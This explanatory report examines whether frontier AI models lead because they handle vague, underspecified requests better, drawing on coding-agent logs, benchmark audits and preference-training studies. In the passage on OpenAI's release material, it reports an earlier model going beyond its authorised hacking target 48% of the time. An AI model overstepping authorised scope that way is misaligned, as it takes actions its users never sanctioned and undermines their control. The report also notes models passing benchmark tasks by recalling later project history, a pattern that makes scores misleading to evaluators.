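# Do frontier AI models lead because they handle vague requests better, rather than because they score higher on benchmarks?

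## The claim and how it could be true or false

Developers and buyers compare AI models mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Benchmark tasks are usually complete and carefully worded, while everyday requests are often short and leave out much of what the user wants. Some people who build and use these models think that frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, lead because they handle such vague requests better, and that benchmarks largely don't measure this ability.

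*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who types "this crashes on empty input—fix it." A benchmark would more likely present the same bug as a bug report from GitHub. If the program loads tables from files, the report might include the name of the function that fails, the error message, the steps that reproduce the crash and the expected result, which is an empty table. A model given only the short request has to choose the result itself. It could return an empty table, stop with a clearer error message, or skip the file and log a warning. Any of these ends the crash, but a user who had one of them in mind may reject the others.

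The short message is an underspecified request because it leaves out information needed to tell which result would satisfy the person making it. The report is a fully specified prompt if it states everything needed to produce a result that passes the checks. Most tasks also have implicit requirements, which are conditions the user would insist on but did not state. For instance, files that do contain data must still load as before.

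Most controlled evidence comes from coding agents, which are models that read and edit a software project and run commands in it over many steps. An agent's success rate is the share of tasks whose final result passes the checks. To measure the prompt's effect, researchers build task families, each containing several versions of one task that differ only in wording or in the information given. Kim and colleagues built 381 families from two established coding benchmarks after finding that real requests contain much less detail than the benchmarks' prompts. Every version in a family has the same task and reference solution, so any change in success rate beyond run-to-run noise comes from the prompt.

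### Three versions of the claim

"Better with vague requests" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may count against another.

The hidden-gap version of the claim is that models with the same benchmark scores differ in how well they handle vague requests. The growing-lead version is that a stronger model's lead over a weaker one grows as prompts become less detailed. The no-carry-over version is that improvements in benchmark scores over time do not carry over to everyday use.

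Two quantities help tell these apart. The lead is the difference in success rate between two models under the same conditions, in percentage points. Retention is a model's success rate on underspecified versions of tasks divided by its success rate on the fully specified versions. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | Model A, full → vague | Model B, full → vague | A's lead, in points | Retention, A and B |
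|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal retention | 80% → 60% | 60% → 45% | 20 → 15 | 75% and 75% |
| Hidden gap | 70% → 60% | 70% → 45% | 0 → 15 | 86% and 64% |
| Growing lead | 80% → 70% | 60% → 40% | 20 → 30 | 88% and 67% |
| Mixed signals | 80% → 64% | 60% → 45% | 20 → 19 | 80% and 75% |

In the equal-retention case, A leads by 20 points when the prompt spells everything out and by 15 when the request is vague. Vagueness lowers A's score more than B's, so the growing-lead version is false here, although A remains the better model to use. Someone who tried both models only on vague requests would see just the 15-point lead and might well credit A with being good at working out what people mean. In the hidden-gap case, a buyer who looked only at the benchmark would see no reason to prefer either model and would miss a 15-point difference.

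In the mixed-signals case, A keeps a larger share of its successes than B does, but its lead still shrinks. This can happen because A starts higher, so it loses more points than B for the same proportional drop. If A scores *a* and B scores *b* on full prompts, with retentions *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the lead grows only when *a*(1 − *r*<sub>A</sub>) is smaller than *b*(1 − *r*<sub>B</sub>). With *a* at 80%, *b* at 60% and B's retention at 75%, A would need a retention above 81.25%. A person choosing a model for casual use should care about the lead on vague prompts, but retention is the better guide to whether A has some special skill at filling gaps.

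Real scores can resemble the equal-retention case. When Kim and colleagues replaced the original benchmark text with realistic requests, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 53.9% to 45.9% and the weaker MiniMax M3 fell from 34.1% to 30.1%. The stronger model kept 85% of its score and the weaker one kept 88%, while the lead shrank from 19.8 points to 15.8. Another pair hints at a hidden gap. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored slightly higher than MiMo V2.5 Pro on the original text (49.7% versus 49.1%) but lower on the realistic requests (41.6% versus 44.0%). The new gap of 2.4 points is modest, though larger than the margin of about one point on each score, and none of the seven models in the experiment was at the frontier when the paper appeared.

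Testing whether benchmark gains carry over to everyday use means comparing a new release's gains on benchmarks with what its users notice. A model might climb from 60% to 80% on a benchmark while a firm that adopts it sees no change in the share of output it can use. Vague requests could be the cause, but the developer may also have trained the model on tasks much like the benchmark's, or the firm's work may depend on something the benchmark never tests, such as keeping track of a long job. The idea that gains don't carry over also fits badly with the rest of the claim, because if recent gains never reach everyday use, the newest models have little practical lead that skill with vague requests could explain.

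### Who makes the claim

The labs make this claim in their release material. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's release page for the model of that name, reports "substantial improvements in understanding user intent." It says the model fills routine gaps from context and asks a focused question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can continue work that does not depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but holds back on consequential decisions.

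OpenAI compares Astra here with its own earlier models, and its score tables do not compare full and vague versions of the same tasks. Astra might simply be a stronger model than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 57.9% against 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and 41.4% against 18.1% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. The two are nearly level on one composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at 61.2 to 60.9. From that score alone, a user who found Astra much better with loose instructions could conclude that benchmarks miss the difference. OpenAI attaches only one figure directly to its statement about intent and behaviour, and it concerns overreach, which is when a model goes beyond what the user's request authorised. Given a difficult or impossible hacking task, and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target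 48% of the time and Astra never did. Avoiding overreach matters to users, but a model that always avoids it could still guess wrong about the empty file.

Anthropic uses similar wording for its most capable generally available model. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a system that "takes on ambiguous problems for days" and handles "large, loosely defined problems" across several code repositories. In the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic adds that testers found the new models communicated more clearly than their predecessors. In his review, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that customers also praised the model's grasp of the user's intent in early testimonials.

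Yet Anthropic recommends a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the starting point for most everyday coding and knowledge work, and Mowshowitz judges Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. If the top model's advantage lies in handling casual requests, we would expect it to show in everyday work, where people make most of them. Perhaps everyday tasks are easy enough that both models succeed even when the request is vague. In that case, difficulty explains Fable's advantage at least as much as vagueness does. Anthropic's descriptions don't separate the two, because a loosely defined project that lasts for days is also long and hard. Anthropic tied the earlier Claude Fable 5's lead to the length and complexity of the task when it launched that model, which is a different claim from the growing-lead version.

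One result in Anthropic's table suggests that the model that better meets written criteria isn't always the one a judge prefers. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 scores 66.1% and Opus 5.5 scores 61.2% against a rubric, a list of criteria for the finished document. But Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead, 1800 to 1785, on the test's Elo rating, which comes from comparing documents with one another.

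In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 for "the most impressive thing I can share with people when you launch" and telling it to be clever. On the first attempt, without feedback, it produced a video at what Mollick considers the level of a human expert. The request is open-ended, but it is less clearly underspecified in the sense used here, because Mollick, unlike the user with the crashing program, left the choice to the model and would have been pleased with many different results. We also cannot tell from this episode where the success came from, since there is no second model or fuller prompt to compare.

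Dean Valentine co-founded a company that uses AI to look for security flaws in large codebases. In *On Recent AI Model Progress* (2025), Valentine recalls replacing OpenAI's GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in parts of the product. Scores on the company's internal tests rose sharply, and the written reports improved too, as though the model were better at "inferring the intent and values behind our prompts." Claude 3.6 and 3.7 brought only small gains, and by March 2025 no other new release had made a significant difference, however good its benchmark results. Other founders told Valentine much the same.

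So Valentine supports the idea that one model was better at reading intent, and also the idea that the benchmark gains of the releases that followed did not carry over to practical use. But Valentine's team also wanted reports only of problems that affected live services, and most models kept reporting harmless code as dangerous even after the team explained this in full. That was a failure to follow instructions, and a model that was perfect at inferring unstated wishes would not necessarily have done better. Valentine's verdict also covers models several generations behind the current ones. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, compared with 17.9% for the version before it. Mowshowitz takes that jump as a sign that the model can do tasks that were previously impossible. This is still a benchmark result, but the test covers work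 much closer to what Valentine thought the benchmarks were missing.

Zencoder (2026), a coding-tool vendor, makes the most explicit argument that benchmarks hide differences between models. It has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells Zenflow, a product that coordinates several models, and its article recommends that kind of coordination because of these differences. Zencoder ran 15 model configurations on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark whose standard prompts spell out interface names, class structures and naming conventions. Success rates ranged from 41.1% to 52.7%. Zencoder says the scores were close because exact specifications turn the job into something like translation, which all the models do about equally well.

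A fault in the testing software then created an accidental second experiment, in which the agents received only a minimal description of each task and the failing tests that a correct solution had to pass. Scores ranged from 32.6% to 78.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had scored less than a point apart under the standard prompts, but here Claude led by more than 16 points.

The experiment would demonstrate the hidden gap well if the tests had not leaked. The leaked tests gave the agents a good deal of information about what the checks required, and most scores went up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 50.7% to 78.9%, a "retention" of 156%, which makes no sense as a measure of what a model keeps when information is missing. Some of the spread also came from differences in how the models responded to apparent problems. OpenAI's Codex models tended to stop work when something looked wrong, and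 Zencoder discovered the leak because one of them noticed the tests and refused to continue. The experiment shows that models with similar benchmark scores can behave very differently in a messier setting, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to vagueness.

### The case for one general ability

A simpler, opposing view is that benchmark scores and usefulness both reflect one general ability. If so, a model that solves harder problems would also guess better what a user meant, and the claim would be wrong to treat these as competing explanations.

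Benchmark statistics support this view. The research group Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden quantities behind many scores. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in scores across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

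Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, put the idea to a harder test, with twelve benchmarks that included four meant to stand in for paid professional work. Among the 96 model configurations with a complete set of scores, the work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Zhu then hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. Three factors predicted the hidden scores better than one did, by a modest amount: the squared error fell by 0.037 on a scale where the scores' total variance is 1. The advantage appeared with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, and reversed with tree-based ones. It also extended to the eight benchmarks that had nothing to do with paid work. A single number therefore loses some information about a model, but what it loses is not some separate talent for real jobs. (Zhu's scores come from the same leaderboard as those in the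 156-model analysis, so the two studies are not independent.)

These correlations are weaker evidence about the claim than they seem. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test, which inflates the agreement between benchmarks, and Zhu found that release date alone accounts for about half the variation in the dominant factor. The claim concerns models competing at the same time, whose differences are smaller and rankings less stable. By contrast, *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, did not reliably rank higher on LMArena, a site that ranks models by human preference. But people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout, so this is weak evidence of how well models infer intent.

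Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for the dominant factor in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so whatever raises it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once. Both would produce much the same benchmark tables. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent explanation because its data has a small second dimension, on which Claude models stand out as strong at multi-step computer tasks and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern matches where Anthropic has put its effort.

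If a single ability determines how well models handle both detailed and vague prompts, models that tie on full prompts should stay roughly tied when detail is removed, and hidden gaps should be rare and small. If the abilities are separate, a developer could train a model on messy, incomplete requests and pull ahead on those without gaining much on benchmarks. We would expect a stronger model to beat a weaker one on vague requests under either view, so the informative test is to take models with equal scores on full prompts and retest them on the same tasks with less information.

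## What real requests leave out that benchmark prompts include

Retesting models with less information is a good guide to everyday use only if researchers remove what people actually leave out. To learn what that is, they need records of what people type when they have work to do.

### How developers work with coding agents

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a record for coding agents. The record consists of sessions from developers who installed Entire, an open-source tool that logs the developer's prompts and the agent's replies and actions. Entire stores the logs in the project's repository, links them to the code that the developer eventually commits, or saves to the project's history, and notes which lines the agent wrote. The collection keeps growing because Baumann and colleagues' software searches GitHub for public projects with such logs and downloads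 them. The first release, in April 2026, held about 6,000 sessions from 205 repositories. By September, the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories.

In 41% of these developers' sessions, the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code, and in 25% it wrote none. The most common specific request, at 18% of prompts, was to explain existing code or behaviour. Writing new code and debugging made up 12% each, so the work that coding benchmarks mostly test accounts for about a quarter of prompts.

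Baumann and colleagues also had a language model sort the sessions by how the user behaved. "Vague requesters" give broad instructions and leave most decisions to the agent. "Expert nitpickers" keep a stable goal and correct the agent's work in detail, while "mind changers" switch goals partway through. Expert nitpickers were the most common type, even in sessions where the agent wrote all the code. This ranking is tentative, because the model's label matched the researchers' own in only 69 of 100 test sessions, but it suggests that many users know quite precisely what they want and reveal it gradually as they react to the agent's work.

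In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of their prompts. Some objections added information, as when one user pointed out a data field the agent had overlooked. Others only reported a mistake, so the rate of objections doesn't measure how much the first request left out.

### What the first request contains

To measure what real requests leave out, Kim and colleagues compared them with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, the two benchmarks from which they built their task families. They looked only at the first request in each session, because benchmarks of this type give the agent one description and no further conversation. They began with 5,851 sessions from the April release and kept 1,589 first requests that asked for new code or debugging. More than half of these were not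 a user's own writing. Claude Code had drafted 523 of them as plans, and a tool called Conductor had wrapped its own text around the prompt in 221. Removing these and some smaller groups left 718 requests, of which 427 concerned bugs and 291 asked for features.

GPT-5.4 then sorted the text of each request into categories from GitHub's standard forms for reporting bugs and requesting features. Human checkers judged its sorting of the real requests fully appropriate 93% of the time. The table shows the share of requests that contain each kind of information.

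| Kind of information | Bugs, real | Bugs, benchmark | Features, real | Features, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem, or the feature wanted | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% | – | – |
| Steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% | – | – |
| Environment, such as software versions | 3.3% | 25.9% | – | – |
| Motivation | – | – | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Anything else, such as links or dates | 26.9% | 47.8% | 29.6% | 53.4% |

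Real requests contained an average of 1.4 kinds of information, compared with 2.9 for benchmark descriptions. Among real requests, 88% gave only the problem, or the problem plus minor context such as a link, compared with 7% of benchmark descriptions. Most real requests (87%) were casual and most benchmark descriptions (94%) were formal, but tone made little difference to how well the agents did.

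Real requests can be long. They averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 for four coding benchmarks. One reason is that users paste in error messages, which Kim and colleagues count as part of the problem. A user could paste fifty lines of error output under the words "fix this", which would tell the agent a lot about what went wrong but perhaps nothing about what should happen instead.

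Part of the gap probably comes from where people are writing. GitHub's bug report form has fields for the expected behaviour and the steps to reproduce the problem, while a chat box is blank. Because Kim and colleagues took their categories from those forms, the categories suit the benchmark text better than chat messages. They also merged SWE-Bench Pro's problem statements with the requirements it lists for each task, so some of the descriptions of desired behaviour in the benchmark text may come from the benchmark's makers rather than from whoever reported the bug.

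A missing category doesn't always make a request underspecified, either. In one of Kim and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to add a "skip-checks" option to a command in Django, a framework for building websites. The request gives no motivation, but most of what the option should do is clear from its name. With many crashes, the desired behaviour is obvious, and an agent working in the project can look up software versions. The share of requests that leave real doubt about what the user wants is probably well below 88%.

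The developers in SWE-chat may also be unusual. They are early adopters who chose to publish their sessions through a new tool, and they work on public projects, so the collection contains no private company code. In the September release, about 16% of sessions came from Entire's own repository. Sessions that developers abandoned without committing anything were never collected, so the data could be missing some of the requests that were too vague to work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions from another logging tool, SpecStory, and the two sets share no repositories. Applying Kim and colleagues' categories to the SpecStory sessions would show whether the pattern depends on Entire's users, although those projects are public too.

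The first message is also only part of the information an agent works from. Many projects have a file of standing instructions for agents, often named AGENTS.md, and some tools carry over notes from earlier sessions. Kim and colleagues' comparison covers none of this, nor the later messages in which nitpickers spell out what they want. It also leaves out 523 plans that Claude Code had written, presumably after an earlier exchange with the user. These plans opened a third of the 1,589 coding requests. Removing them makes sense for a study of how people write, but it makes the agents' instructions look sparser than they were.

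### Why benchmark prompts are so complete

Benchmark descriptions are more complete partly because benchmark makers threw out or repaired the unclear ones. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, was much messier. Its makers started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 projects and kept 2,294 after filtering them by rule and running each project's tests before and after the change (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025, *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*). This confirmed that the tests could detect the fix, but not that the written issue told the agent what the tests would require.

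Some benchmark prompts leave out information that a model needs to pass. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reports that the code ignores a setting called "copy" and asks whether they have missed something. To pass, a model had to make the library issue a warning in the exact words that its developers chose in a later discussion. The model couldn't see the discussion or the tests.

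OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how the company dealt with such tasks. It recruited 93 software developers experienced in Python to screen 1,699 of them. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the description was, and again on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped any task that received a 2 or 3 from at least one developer, along with tasks that had other major faults. The developers flagged 38% of tasks for underspecified descriptions and 61% for unfair tests. In total, 68% of tasks failed, and OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

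OpenAI wanted to measure how well models do software engineering, partly to judge the risks of autonomous systems, and it considered underspecified tasks "unfair" for that purpose. If the description omits something the tests require, a failure is weak evidence about the model's ability. Screening the tasks roughly doubled GPT-4o's score with the best available setup, from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2%.

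The same screening removed much of the useful evidence about which model copes best with vague requests. It also removed tasks that would not have helped answer this question, such as the one from scikit-learn, because understanding what the user wanted would not reveal the wording of the warning. A description could pass without covering every category in the table above. For example, the developers gave the best possible rating to a bug report with only a title, a few lines of code and the resulting error, and nothing about the desired behaviour.

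Every SWE-Bench Pro task includes added requirements that state the behaviour the tests will check, and some also include the kind of interface details that Zencoder described. These additions make it easier to attribute failures to the model, but they also give the agent much of what it would have to work out from an ordinary user's request.

Even careful screening left some task descriptions incomplete. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve reliably. In 19% of them, the tests checked for functions that the description never mentioned. Newer models could sometimes pass such tasks because their training data included the project's later history. In one case, the tests required a new "edit_only" setting that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written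 reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which version of Django had introduced the setting. Benchmark scores don't show whether a model passed by remembering such details or by correctly guessing what the user wanted.

Some researchers now take their tasks from real sessions instead. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), for example, presents CropChat, a benchmark that draws on SWE-chat.

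### What people ask chatbots

Only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. About 49% asked for information or advice, and 40% asked the model to produce something or carry out a task.

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, derived six common uses from a survey of Danish workers and checked them against data on more than four million prompts to Claude. People used the models to summarise, get technical help, review work, structure data, generate content and look things up. Miller and Tang could match only four of these to a suitable existing benchmark. Their study gives evidence about the kinds of work people bring to a chatbot, but it can't show how much people leave out of their requests, because they wrote the example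 prompts themselves.

Estimates of how often real chats leave out needed information vary widely. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) examined 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. They classified more than 23% as severely underspecified, meaning that the missing information made a good answer difficult. One was a request for places to park "near 72nd St" that did not name a city. They suspect that the share is higher among beginners, since many OpenAssistant users had experience writing prompts.

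Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, studied 3,580 queries, most of them from Chatbot Arena, the ranking site that later became LMArena. They classed 18% as incomplete, meaning essential information was missing. But all three language models they asked agreed that 1,881 of the queries, more than half, needed further context. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more than 75% of 500 real ChatGPT queries lacked the detail needed for a concrete answer.

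Much of this spread comes from differences in definition, as Malaviya and colleagues' two figures for the same queries show. "Is coffee good for you?" is a complete question, but the best answer depends on whether the person has high blood pressure. The lower figures are probably more relevant to the claim about frontier models. About 76% of the queries in their sample were open-ended, and someone who asks how antibiotics work may be happy with many different answers, so a model doesn't need special insight into that person to satisfy them.

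All these figures rely on labels assigned by language models. The 500 ChatGPT queries come from WildChat, whose conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 (*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, 2026), and people may have changed how they write to chatbots since then.

The difference between clear benchmark prompts and vague user requests is also smaller outside coding. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) applied an automatic classifier to several widely used question-answering benchmarks. The classifier labelled 15.9% of the questions in TriviaQA and 53.4% of those in FRAMES as underspecified. A model's score on such a benchmark may already depend partly on how well the model guesses what the questions mean.

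People leave things out to save time, or because they aren't yet sure what they want, as Malaviya and colleagues point out. They also leave things out when they have the full details in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which people had to pass on complete instructions through a chat interface. They conveyed everything only 34% of the time.

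## How models fill gaps from what they have learned

When a request leaves something out, a model can look for the missing part in the project's files or ask the user. Before it does either, it already has some idea from its training of what the user probably wants.

### From a request to a guess

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, describe an underspecified programming request as a set of programs that all fit its wording, including the one the user wants. For the request to fix the crash on empty input, the set includes programs that produce an empty table, a clearer error or a logged warning.

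Training makes some ways of filling a gap more probable than others. A model writes by repeatedly picking the next piece of text according to probabilities, which are shaped by the code in its training data. If similar programs usually return an empty table, the model will probably write code that does the same, often without mentioning that there was a choice.

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a model making such a choice without telling the user. The researchers showed text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, two requests to create cloud storage for a named person, each with the correct command. Both people had Japanese names, and both commands placed the storage in Japan. When the next request used a non-Japanese name, such as Margaret Richards, the model sometimes kept the Japanese region and sometimes switched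 to another. It switched far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Nothing in the command explained the choice, and a user could easily overlook the region in a longer command.

An ideal assistant would consider how likely each intention is and how much each response would be worth to a user who had it. For each response *r*, it would add up the following over all the intentions *i*, and then choose the response with the highest total:

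EV(*r*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> P(*i* | prompt, context) × V(*r*, *i*)

P is the probability of the intention given the prompt and its context, and V is the value of the response under that intention. The table uses invented numbers to apply the rule to the crashing program.

| Response | Wants an empty table (50%) | Wants a clearer error (30%) | Wants a skip and a warning (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
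| Return an empty table | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Stop with a clearer error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Skip the file and log a warning | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.59 |

The user most likely wants an empty table, but the warning is the better choice. An empty table would hide the missing data from a user who wanted to know about it, while a warning is at least tolerable to everyone. But if the project's other loading functions all stop with an error, the probability that the user wants the clearer error might rise to 80%, with 10% for each of the other two options. The error would then score 0.80, against 0.40 for the warning.

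The rule is a useful standard for judging what models do, although nobody programs a model with such a table. A model can fall short of it by misjudging what people mean or how much trouble a wrong guess would cause them. It can also guess correctly and then write faulty code. So a higher success rate on vague requests doesn't by itself show that a model is better at guessing.

### What each stage of training contributes

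In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. This teaches it a lot about what people usually mean, but the most likely continuation of a request isn't always a response to it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with more story prompts, including one about a child with an imaginary friend. That would be a sensible way to continue a web page of writing exercises.

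Training on human preferences adds information about what people usually like. Ouyang and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers, and the model learned to imitate them. Then the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict these rankings. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that a contractor prefers one answer to the other:

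P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. In the last step, the researchers adjusted the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the version that imitated the contractors.

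The contractors also had to infer what each prompt's writer wanted, and were told to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Their scores therefore reflect what they thought the user meant as well as what they liked, so preference training affects both parts of the rule. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which limits how well any single score can represent them all.

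The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When the researchers added examples to GPT-3's prompt to improve its answers, the figure was still 71%. The contractors even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

These results are early evidence that a model can become more useful without scoring higher on benchmarks. Preference training initially lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some pretraining text. They also trained separate versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of benchmark-style tasks. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. However, the developers of today's frontier models all use some form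 of preference training, so it can explain one model's lead over another only if some developers do it better.

Preference training can also teach a model habits that don't help the user. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed some possibilities. They suspect that this hedging came partly from their instruction to reward humility.

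### Scale and feedback in an early test

Tamkin and colleagues tested how well people and models work out an unclear task. They built AmbiBench, a set of six small classification tasks in which every sentence has two features that could decide its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place, so either could be the reason it is labeled X.

In one experiment, people and language models saw two labelled sentences and an instruction that named the relevant feature. People were almost perfect, and OpenAI's two most capable models with feedback training came close. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without feedback training did poorly, and so did smaller models that had it.

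In another experiment, the instruction didn't say which feature determined the right label. People and models labelled 20 sentences one at a time, learning the right answer after each. Text-davinci-002, which had feedback training, beat the human participants, though Tamkin and colleagues warn that some people may have been tired or distracted. Feedback training made the largest model much better at this task but made a mid-sized one worse. Without feedback training, the mid-sized model did better than the largest, so neither size nor feedback training was enough alone. However, OpenAI had not published the sizes of its feedback-trained models, so the comparison can't cleanly separate the two effects.

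Every model performed well below an ideal learner, which guesses at random until the examples rule out one of the features and then makes no mistakes. It follows the expected-value rule in a simple case where two intentions are equally likely and every error is equally bad.

Tamkin and colleagues then trained the plain 175-billion-parameter model on 272 ambiguous exercises from four of the tasks, and it matched text-davinci-002 on the two remaining tasks. Training on similar exercises without the ambiguity brought no improvement. So a developer can improve this skill directly with a small amount of the right training material, and it is plausible that otherwise similar models have hidden differences in it. However, the sentences in these exercises had only two features, while a request in a software project may have dozens of possible readings.

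When the researchers asked, models that had labelled the sentences correctly often couldn't name the feature they had used. This suggests that asking a model what it has assumed won't always reveal the assumption.

### Which unstated requirements models meet

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet unstated requirements when giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. For each task, they collected 20 plausible requirements from existing prompts, GPT-4o's suggestions and mistakes in models' answers. They kept a newly suggested requirement only if at least one of three human reviewers considered it important. One requirement was that travel advice should mention the visa rules for the places it suggests.

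Each prompt stated ten of the requirements and left out the other ten. The researchers varied which ten they stated so that every requirement appeared equally often, then compared how often answers met each requirement when it was stated and when it was left out. They checked the answers with short programs or with a language model, whose judgements agreed with people's 95.6% of the time.

Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which answers met it by 22.6% on average. Still, Yang and colleagues counted a model as guessing an unstated requirement if its answers met it at least 98% of the time, and this happened in 41.1% of cases. Models guessed 70.7% of formatting requirements, such as avoiding special characters, but only 22.9% of requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning about bad weather. The reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of unstated requirements,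 about a fifth more than the weaker Llama 3.3 70B. That fits the idea that stronger models fill gaps better, but the difference is modest.

Much of this success probably comes from habit. A model that opens every explanation with a summary will satisfy most people who want one, without inferring anything about the user. Habit helps less with requirements that depend on the situation, where the model has to detect that a traveller is going abroad or that a trip falls in the rainy season.

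Habits can also disappear when a developer updates a model. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. After an update, the rate at which models met a requirement fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write answers that were easy to skim. Results for unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as results for stated ones.

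This suggests one way that benchmark gains could fail to carry over to vague requests. A new release might follow explicit instructions better, and so score higher on fully specified benchmarks, but lose a behavior that users relied on without ever asking for it. Those users could reasonably think the model had got worse.

Stating every requirement in the prompt doesn't reliably make models meet them all. When a prompt stated a single requirement, answers met it 98.7% of the time. When it stated 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflict with each other, and models seem to overlook others in a long list. For instance, GPT-4o's rate for using analogies and examples when explaining code fell by 81.3%. Yang and colleagues got better results by using an automatic search to choose which requirements to state. For Llama 3.3, this raised the average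 by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, partly by dropping requirements that the model met without being told.

(The 85.0% and the 41.1% measure different things. The first is an average rate, while the second is the share of unstated requirements that models met almost every time.)

A fully specified prompt therefore also tests how well a model keeps track of many instructions at once. A model that does this badly will score low on full prompts, so its retention will overstate its skill at filling gaps. The models in this study are now old, and current ones may handle long lists of instructions more reliably.

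### Why repeated answers can agree and still be wrong

A cautious user might give a model the same request several times and trust the answer if it stays the same. Some research tools automate this and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign that the request was unclear. Richter and Papadakis tested whether unclear requests produce disagreement.

One of their examples, from a benchmark of short Python problems called MBPP, is to write a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote a function that returns the largest number, but the benchmark's tests require the largest integer. For a list of 3 and 4.5, the model's function would return 4.5, while the tests would require 3.

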